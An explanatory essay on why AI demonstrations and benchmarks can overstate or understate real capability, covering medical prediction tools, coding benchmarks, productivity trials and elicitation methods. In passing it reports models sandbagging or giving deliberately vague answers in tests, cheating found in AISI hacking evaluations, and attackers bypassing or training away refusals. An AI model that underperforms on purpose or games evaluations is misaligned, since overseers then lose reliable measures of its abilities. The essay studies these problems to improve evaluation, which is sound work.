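In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version's AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and between 0.85 and 0.92 at the other three. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim held up. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

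Even so, most of the new version's alerts are false, because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 18 of every 1,000 visits in the study involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model catches 11 of those 18 but also raises an alert in about 40 of the other 982 visits, so only about one alert in five is right. Hospitals can't copy one another's settings, since catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without that step. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

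### Patients who leave out the important symptom

A medical exam question gives a model all the facts it needs, but a worried person at home may forget to mention a symptom or not realise that it matters.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which members of the public read medical scenarios and said what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some people used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, and no better than the control group. Users often left out relevant details and did not always recognise the right suggestion when a chatbot made it.

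Losses at each stage of a conversation can compound. Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 90% of the time, and the user picks it out from the other suggestions 70% of the time. The user gets the right answer in only 38% of cases (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7), though the model would score 90% on an exam.

Researchers have also imitated such users. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions like those people might type when trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The two groups agreed only 34% of the time, so on most answers one group apparently accepted what the other rejected. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of the model's accuracy, but the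 disagreement suggests that ordinary users would have trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

Users with some training can gain a great deal from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, and those without it 32.4%. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the answer and none of the others did. These results probably differ from the Oxford trial's partly because medical students know which facts to give the model and can judge its reply. But the two trials also used different cases, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

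The difference between 77.5% and 32.4% is an example of uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. An exam score does not measure uplift, because the model takes the exam alone. To find where the losses occur, researchers need results for the model alone, people alone and the two together, as in the Oxford trial. Laboratory trials with novices make a similar comparison to test whether models help people with dangerous biology.

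The Oxford trial used chatbots from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but even a perfect exam score would not show that. Finding out would take another trial with ordinary users.

### Code that passes its tests

AI developers often measure programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program marks each answer by running tests on the model's code. In a real project, people called maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's code.

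METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the models' results to allow for how strict or inconsistent reviewers can be. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR counted that as 50% (34 ÷ 68).

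After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the problem, so the tests had missed a real fault.

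Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks that better prompts could address many of the complaints about quality. The same test result can overstate how useful a model is with a plain prompt and understate what it could do with more elicitation.

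Automatic marking can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to check one particular fix, which may fail a different fix that works just as well. In a small sample, METR found this in only one of 27 problems, so leniency was the larger problem in its study.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It improved on the previous Claude model tested mainly in code quality, so today's models may well have a smaller gap. However, METR found that the automatic scores were rising faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, by about 9.6 points a year. This difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

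### Do programmers save time?

Even code that a maintainer would accept may not save anyone time. In early 2025 the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and many experts expected them to speed up programmers. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

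A tool that writes good code quickly can still slow people down. Suppose a task takes an expert an hour, half of it spent writing code and half understanding the problem and testing. An AI tool cuts the writing to five minutes, but the expert spends ten minutes on instructions and waiting, and another 25 checking and correcting the result. The task now takes 70 minutes, or 17% longer. Experts who know the project well are the most likely to lose time, because they would have written the code quickly anyway.

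The slowdown has probably since turned into a speed-up. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original group (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

METR believes that the true speed-up was larger, because programmers' reluctance to work without AI skewed the experiment. Some refused to join if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a programmer's tasks by 80% and makes no difference to the other half. If all the tasks normally take the same time, the average saving is 40%. But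 if the programmer submits only the second half, the measured saving will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests large gains, but it is less reliable than a sound trial would be. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. People may be poor judges of these gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they were mindful of past gaps between perceived and measured gains.

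Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that researchers there were therefore getting more than twice as much done, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality may not hold, at least for the industry as a whole. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the analytics company Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

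### Help from the presenter

In all these cases the system really did what the test recorded. Sometimes the presenter also helps the system, or edits the recording. (Showing one success out of many tries is another way to mislead an audience, and needs no editing.)

In December 2023 Google released a video to promote Gemini, its new model. A person draws pictures, moves objects and makes hand gestures, and Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. Google said in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It also confirmed that its staff had used still images from the footage and typed prompts, rather than live video and speech. In one scene the person makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini seems to recognise the game without help. In the written version that Google published, staff showed the model all three gestures together and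 gave it a hint that they were part of a game.

Gemini really could recognise the game under those conditions. But someone had chosen the right moments from the footage and told the model what kind of answer to look for. A user pointing a phone at a friend would have needed the software to do both. The video gave no success rate, so nobody could use it to calculate the size of the gap. The written version was much better evidence, because readers could see the inputs and try them.

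Google has since built something like the product in the video. In 2025 its Gemini app became able to talk with users about live pictures from a phone's camera.

### Demonstrations that led to working products

Driverless cars are the best-known example of a demonstration that eventually led to a working product. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none finished. The next year five vehicles completed a desert course. In 2007 several teams finished a DARPA race on mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired engineers from the leading teams and started the project that became Waymo. In 2020 Waymo opened rides with no human driver to the general public in Phoenix, and it now sells them in several American cities.

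The 2005 race was good evidence that a car could drive itself over a long distance, but the desert course had no pedestrians, so the race didn't show that the car could deal with them. The remaining work took 15 years and a lot of money.

The races were also more trustworthy than a promotional video. DARPA chose the course, so the teams could not pick one that suited their vehicles. Each team had to perform on race day, and the public saw the failures as well as the successes. No vehicle finished one year and five finished the next, so observers could tell that the technology had improved quickly.

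Medical AI has also had successes, including Google's eye-screening system, despite its trouble in the Thai clinics. Google also tested a system for detecting breast cancer, first on old scans and then in working clinics. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system found more cancers than the first human reader in both settings. In the clinics, its rate of false alarms was statistically equivalent to the human reader's, and it produced a reading in 17.7 minutes, compared with more than two days for the first human reading.

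### How often do demonstrations mislead?

A list of famous failures can't show how often demonstrations mislead people, because it leaves out the demonstrations that turned out well. Ten misleading demonstrations would be 20% of the total if companies gave 50 over the same period, but only 0.2% if they gave 5,000.

Such lists are also biased in both directions. Journalists are more likely to write about a collapse at a well-known company than about a product that works, which makes failures seem too common. But many weak products disappear before anyone investigates them, so other failures go uncounted. The cases in this section have a similar bias, since most were included because somebody measured a gap. They show how a gap can arise and how large it can be, but not how often gaps occur.

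To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose a group of demonstrations before knowing the results and then follow all of them. Patel and colleagues took a step in this direction by reviewing every published outside test they could find of the prediction tools that Epic sells to hospitals. For six tools, the AUC from outside studies can be compared with Epic's own figure.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside studies |
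|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

All six tools did worse in outside studies than in Epic's own tests, but for two of them the difference was only 0.01. Most of the tools had a much smaller gap than the sepsis model, so judging by that model alone would overstate the typical shortfall.

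Some of the larger differences may partly reflect which patients researchers chose to study. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 among 215,731 older adults, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two much smaller groups of people with cancer. The review also leaves out tools that nobody outside Epic has tested. It covers only one company's prediction software, so we can't use it to estimate how often robot videos or chatbot demonstrations mislead.

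### False, or too early?

A demonstration is false if the system did not do what its presenters led the audience to believe, as in the Gemini video, where the model was not following live video. It is too early if the system did do it but developers still need years to make it reliable, as with the DARPA races and the perfect Waymo ride of 2014. People often call a demonstration fake when the product merely took longer than they had hoped.

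A later success doesn't make a false demonstration true. Gemini's live camera feature arrived more than a year after the video, in a later version of the product. Epic's second sepsis model works much better than the first, but it is a different kind of model and Epic trained it differently. Hospitals that bought the first one in 2018 did not get the performance they expected.

Supporters can also use "too early" to excuse any failure, since they can always ask for more time. A prediction is only testable if it includes a date and a level of performance. For example, "cars will drive themselves" could never be proved wrong, unlike "by 2020 a company will sell driverless rides to the public in ten cities", which turned out to be false.

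People who plan safeguards have to distinguish a model that completed a dangerous task only because a tester gave it the crucial step from one that completed the task unaided in one try out of ten. The first result may be little help in predicting what the next model can do. In the second case, a somewhat better model may succeed most of the time, so evaluators should repeat the test as soon as such a model exists. A hospital that needs a working product this year can ignore the distinction, because neither system is ready.

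## How far do tests understate what a model can do?

Most of the systems described so far did worse in real use than in a demonstration or test. But tests can also understate what a determined user could get from a model. The size of this shortfall, called the elicitation gap, varies widely. New scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting buffer overflows, but other teams have worked hard on a model's scaffolding and gained very little.

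Weak prompts, missing tools, tight limits on computing time and safety refusals can all stop a model from showing what it can do. With a wrong answer key, correct answers count as mistakes. A score from an old or small model may be right for that model but too low for the better ones that readers assume it covers.

### Early measurements

A five-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Developers can usually improve a model by training it with more computing power, or compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which they would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model with a new tool does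 as well as a model without the tool trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

One of the survey's examples is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so many more people can afford to enhance a model than to build one. But some techniques take much more compute to run. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and pick the best used about 200 times as much compute per answer.

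Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with everything, so a model that gains as much on one test as it would from 20 times the training compute isn't as good overall as one trained with that much compute.

METR (2024) measured some gains directly, on 195 tasks such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. It first tested several versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffolding. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%, an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions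 at each step. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, and the gain was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that a test of a half-trained model can greatly understate what the model can do, but that dramatic gains are harder to get from a model its developer has already trained well. METR called the second conclusion tentative. It could not change the model's internal parameters directly, and most of its tasks were not dangerous. Developers may have put less work into dangerous abilities, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them.

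A year later METR found a much larger gain in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which tested how well models could speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. The benchmark's creators had used minimal scaffolding and spent less than $1 per problem, and the models made the code only 1.05 times as fast on average. When METR gave the same models better scaffolding, better prompts and up to 300 attempts per problem, they made the code 1.81 times as fast. The project took about four weeks of engineering time. The models had very little help in the original kernel test, which probably explains much of the difference from 2024.

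### Prompts and tools

A prompt can lower a model's score by asking for an immediate answer when the model would do better working through the problem first, or by not making clear what form the answer should take. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that testers make choices at each stage of a test that can change the result. The Decoder, reporting Epoch's work, says one model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on such choices. Popular testing programs differ in how they word the same questions and how much randomness they allow in the answers.

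Missing tools lower a model's score when it has to do without help what a user would do with software. A model that can't run code has to predict what the code will do, and it can't find its mistakes by testing. But some models need a given tool less than testers might expect. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with and without web search. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The researchers think the models had memorised much of the physics literature, so they could reproduce formulas that a person would have to look up.

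Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding matters. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared results for 18 models on tests of agents (models that work in steps and use tools). Most scaffolds built for a particular benchmark gave higher accuracy than a general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. *How good is your harness?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) found that on one set of command-line tasks, picking the best scaffold helped about as much as picking the best model.

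Other comparisons found much smaller differences between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, and success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither tool did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the simpler scaffold in 50.7% of the samples.

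These findings are compatible if replacing a poor scaffold helps a lot but competent scaffolds all do about equally well. Even among competent scaffolds, Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in how much text models processed per solved task. In a test with a fixed budget, a wasteful scaffold can lower the score because the model uses up the budget before it finishes.

Better scaffolding can also make a field seem to progress faster than it does. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffolding, software environment and limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores improved significantly when Epoch reran key models, and Epoch now leaves the old results off its main graph.

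### Computing time and repeated tries

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing gets no credit.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the effect of these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger compute budgets than usual.

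| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
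| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Programming gains were small partly because the limits were already generous. Scores on the two programming benchmarks were about 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, but the extra tokens hardly helped in medicine. AISI suggests that more computing time is most useful when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

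The models could also submit many answers to each question, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points over their first answers, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points if they did not. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but someone with an open question in medicine usually can't. Even without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. Some of the gain therefore depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer.

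AISI found its largest effects in hacking tasks. It measures performance on these by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from a higher limit than older ones. With the higher limit, the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper.

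A run at the higher limit is fairly cheap, at about $10 on average according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

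Some agents stop long before they reach their limit. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers on the blog joelbkr, describes a test that gives agents ten hours to improve a small AI model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. On another benchmark, each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages, but the agents spent at most a few dollars per task.

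Raising a model's token limit does not always improve its score, even when the model often reaches that limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit in about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed. Much larger budgets barely raised its success rate, so it was probably using the tokens without getting closer to a solution. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times the usual token budget in Claude Code, and the estimated time horizon hardly changed. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't show that it is too low. Evaluators have to raise it and see whether the score rises.

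A common solution is to report the score at which a model levels off, but METR (2026) notes that this figure isn't well defined if the score never levels off. Evaluators could instead choose a score and report how large a budget a model needs to reach it, though this works only if the model can reach that score.

### Refusals

Safety training can make a model refuse questions that it could answer, so its score depends on how evaluators count refusals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. If refusals count as wrong answers, the score is 45%. If the evaluators leave them out, it is 75% (45 ÷ 60). A user who can get past the refusals could get correct answers to anywhere from 45% to 85% of the questions, depending on how many of the 40 the model can answer. Its accuracy on the 60 is a poor guide to its accuracy on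 the 40, because it probably refused the most dangerous questions.

Refusals are harder to notice in long tasks. A model may complete nine steps and decline the tenth, or give a deliberately vague answer, and an automatic marker will record either as an ordinary failure. A model that is sandbagging may not openly refuse anything. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reading the failed attempts and reporting refusals separately.

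Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A test of what ordinary users can get from a company's chatbot should count refusals as failures, because they are part of the product. But refusals offer much less protection once people can download the model and train it further, or find a prompt that gets round them. To estimate the danger from these people, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as Barnett and Thiergart suggested.

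### Older and smaller models

By the time a study of an AI model appears, developers have often released better ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind this leaves academic research. They searched a database of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 that mentioned language models. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model extracted the details from the papers, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

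One study of papers that tested AI models compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, more powerful Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested and available models grew by 4.07 points a year. In early 2026, the most common model in the papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

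The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse gave a test date. For the rest, the researchers generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If it happened earlier, the best model available would have been weaker and the gap smaller. Assuming 365 days lowers the median to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had the other data needed, the median was 3.52 points. These papers may not be typical, since medical papers gave a date far more often than programming papers did. The evidence that research is behind is strong, but the typical gap could be much smaller than 10.45 points.

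Some researchers test a cheaper model when a better one from the same family is available. One study identified 4,014 such papers, in which the median gap between the two models was 12.63 points. But most of these papers involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which only just met the study's rule that the two models be released no more than 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, would exclude that pair and reduce the median to 8.54 points.

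Many papers also leave out the model's settings. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and users can often turn this off. Of 524 full-text articles on such models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the setting. About 52.5% of abstracts also drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, not just the models in the study. A paper on one small model with reasoning off could therefore be read as evidence that AI in general can't diagnose patients.

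Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses can compound. If nine factors, such as the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, each leave 95% of a model's performance, together they leave 63% (0.95⁹). At 90% each, they leave 39%. The calculation assumes that the factors are independent, which they seldom are. If a weak prompt and a missing tool cause the same tasks to fail, multiplying counts the same loss twice. If a good prompt can make up for a missing tool, and the tool for a weak prompt, losing both lowers performance by more than the calculation predicts.

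The researchers also worked through a real programming benchmark, where nine such steps lowered a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the steps used direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involved a change to an older model. The other six were estimates. The example therefore illustrates how large the combined loss might be but doesn't measure it.

Their main caveat is that a paper's conclusions may still be correct even if it tested an old model. They did not repeat any of the tests, and a newer model might fail them too. They had also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use models further behind the best available, but they found no sign of this.

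This kind of error matters most to people who rely on published research, such as doctors and officials. A developer deciding on safeguards can test its own newest model, but it still has to choose the right prompts, tools and budget.

### Wrong answer keys

GPT-6 Astra's final score on the physics test by Chandra and colleagues was 49 out of 50, but at first it seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers reviewed those answers with the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each time, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

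Errors in a test's answer key lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 of the official answers are wrong. A model that gets 40% of the questions right loses about 20 marks, but a model that gets 98% right loses about 49. The second model then scores 93.1% and appears to have made 69 mistakes, although 49 of those answers are correct. This assumes that the faulty questions are no harder than the others and that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. No model could score above 95% without matching some of the wrong answers, so the test would also hide further progress.

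The problem seems to affect other physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-mark answers, found broken evaluations, and concluded that models were already close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks.

Checking only the answers marked wrong can bias a score, because the check can raise the score but never lower it. An evaluator should also check a sample of the answers marked right. The bias matters less in the physics test, where the answers were numbers that would be very hard to guess.

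### Do the gains carry over to real work?

A score obtained through heavy elicitation can overstate how well a model would do in practice. Engineers who spend weeks on one benchmark may be learning its peculiarities, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialised scaffolds may not work well elsewhere. A benchmark may also include a signal that the model has succeeded, which real work often lacks. Programming benchmarks overstated practical ability even without special elicitation. In METR's comparison, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

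METR similarly cautioned that its kernel results did not show that models could automate the work of kernel engineers. The benchmark started from simple code that left plenty of room for improvement, and each problem used only one chip. Leading AI companies probably spend about five years of engineers' time optimising each new model design. The agents never produced anything as sophisticated as the best kernels by human experts, and they failed when METR asked them to adapt one of those kernels to new requirements.

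In physics, Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in the research process, after somebody has found a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. In their experience, AI agents were not good at choosing interesting problems or at switching to an easier one when they got stuck, though they could not quantify this. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by agents working alone, despite the near-perfect score.

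The objection is weaker when the elicitation uses things real users also have, such as web access or a larger budget, or when the real task is close to the test. Researchers can partly check the objection by developing their methods on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another. METR did this in 2024, and its better prompts and tools added only eight points, which was not statistically significant.

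The kernel project had a more encouraging result. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions to the original problems, then tested it on 14 new problems based on more modern AI systems. The training closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer model that was better at the task. METR warned that the sample was small. The gain carried over to the new problems, but these were also short, self-contained tasks that a program could mark.

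## How can anyone tell whether elicitation was thorough enough?

A model's failure on a test can't prove that it lacks an ability, so evaluators have to make the more modest argument that people likely to misuse the model won't get much more out of it than the evaluators did. An outsider judging that argument needs to know how competently the evaluators worked and how their resources compare with an attacker's, and needs some reason to believe that the model was trying.

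### The AI Security Institute's protocol

In July 2025 AISI described a checklist it had written so that all its teams would run elicitation experiments in the same way. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation is "part science, part craft", and a method that works for one model or task often doesn't work for another. A team that follows the checklist would do roughly the following:

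1. Run the model in a simple set-up to get a baseline, so that the team can measure how much each later change adds.
2. Choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study to find problems before paying for the full experiment.
3. Look for egregious failures and fix them. If the software cuts off half the instructions, for example, a low score tells the team about the bug and nothing about the model.
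4. Work through the known ways of improving performance. These include prompts that ask the model to reason step by step, tools such as a command line, scaffolds that let the model revise its work, and several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers.
5. Score the best set-up on tasks that the team did not use to develop it.
6. Report what failed as well as what worked, in a standard format, so that other teams don't repeat the same experiments.

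A team could keep trying new prompts and tools forever. If several very different methods barely improve the model's performance, the team has some evidence that it is near the model's limit. Five variations on one prompt are much weaker evidence, because they may all miss the same thing. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

### Why evaluators tune on some tasks and score on others

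Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving any task, whichever prompt it gets. Some prompts will do better than others by luck. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability by about 12 percentage points. On 50 new tasks, the winning prompt would score about 30%.

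Overstating an AI's competence in a safety test can cause a false alarm. It can also lead the evaluator to keep a prompt that did well by chance and drop a better one.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists tuning and scoring on the same data among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance refers evaluators to AISI's protocol and recommends splitting the tasks three ways. The evaluator explores two to five tasks by hand to see how the model behaves, then tunes prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks. Nobody looks at the remaining 20–30% until the tuning is finished.

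Splitting the tasks between tuning and scoring makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves only 20 to 30 for scoring, and if a model solves 12 out of 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The split percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share of them.

The tasks used to tune a scaffold also have to be similar enough to the tasks used to score it. If a team tunes a scaffold on attacks against websites and scores it on code-breaking, a low score may only mean that the scaffold doesn't suit code-breaking.

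The International Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores. A much lower score may mean that the company running the model for the evaluator has set it up badly. Evaluators should check successful runs as well as failed ones, because a model may find the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

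### What a person could draw out, and what a model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons a test score can be too low. Someone may get more out of the model than the testers did by giving it better tools or training it further. Or the model may do more in real use than in the test because real inputs trigger behaviour that the test inputs did not. Redwood calls the methods for limiting these errors human-bounding and generalisation-bounding elicitation, respectively.

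In human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers (a red team) stands in for the attacker. In generalisation-bounding elicitation, the evaluators build a version of the model to stand in for the worst it might plausibly do in use. Either method gives an upper bound only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

For a human attacker, testers can compare their own labour and skill with the attacker's. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model and are probably each more skilled. The comparison assumes that the model and the tools around it stay the same. If outside researchers publish a better scaffold next year, attackers can use it, so the old test no longer puts an upper bound on what they could do with the model.

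It is harder to bound what the model itself might do. One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to assist with any request. This works only if the evaluators have thought of all the likely reasons for underperformance and the helpful-only training has removed most of them. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up during that training, so the developer could train it away. Underperformance limited to a few crucial tests might never show up, so the evaluators would need separate evidence that it was unlikely.

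The other approach is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, or on tasks like it. This makes different assumptions:

- If the model would hold back in the final test, it must also hold back in the practice tasks. Otherwise the training has nothing to correct. With only ten dangerous tasks, five for practice and five for the test, one of the test tasks may be unlike anything the model practised.
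- The training must reward the model's best work. Human graders may not recognise an excellent answer in a field where the model knows more than they do.
- The training must actually change the behaviour it penalises.

Training a model to copy human experts can also fail because the method that works best for a person may not work best for a model. Redwood points out that in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model that copied the humans might do worse.

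Even with a sound bound on the proxy tasks, the evaluators still have to estimate the danger in the real world.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and train it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that safety tests of such a model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it.

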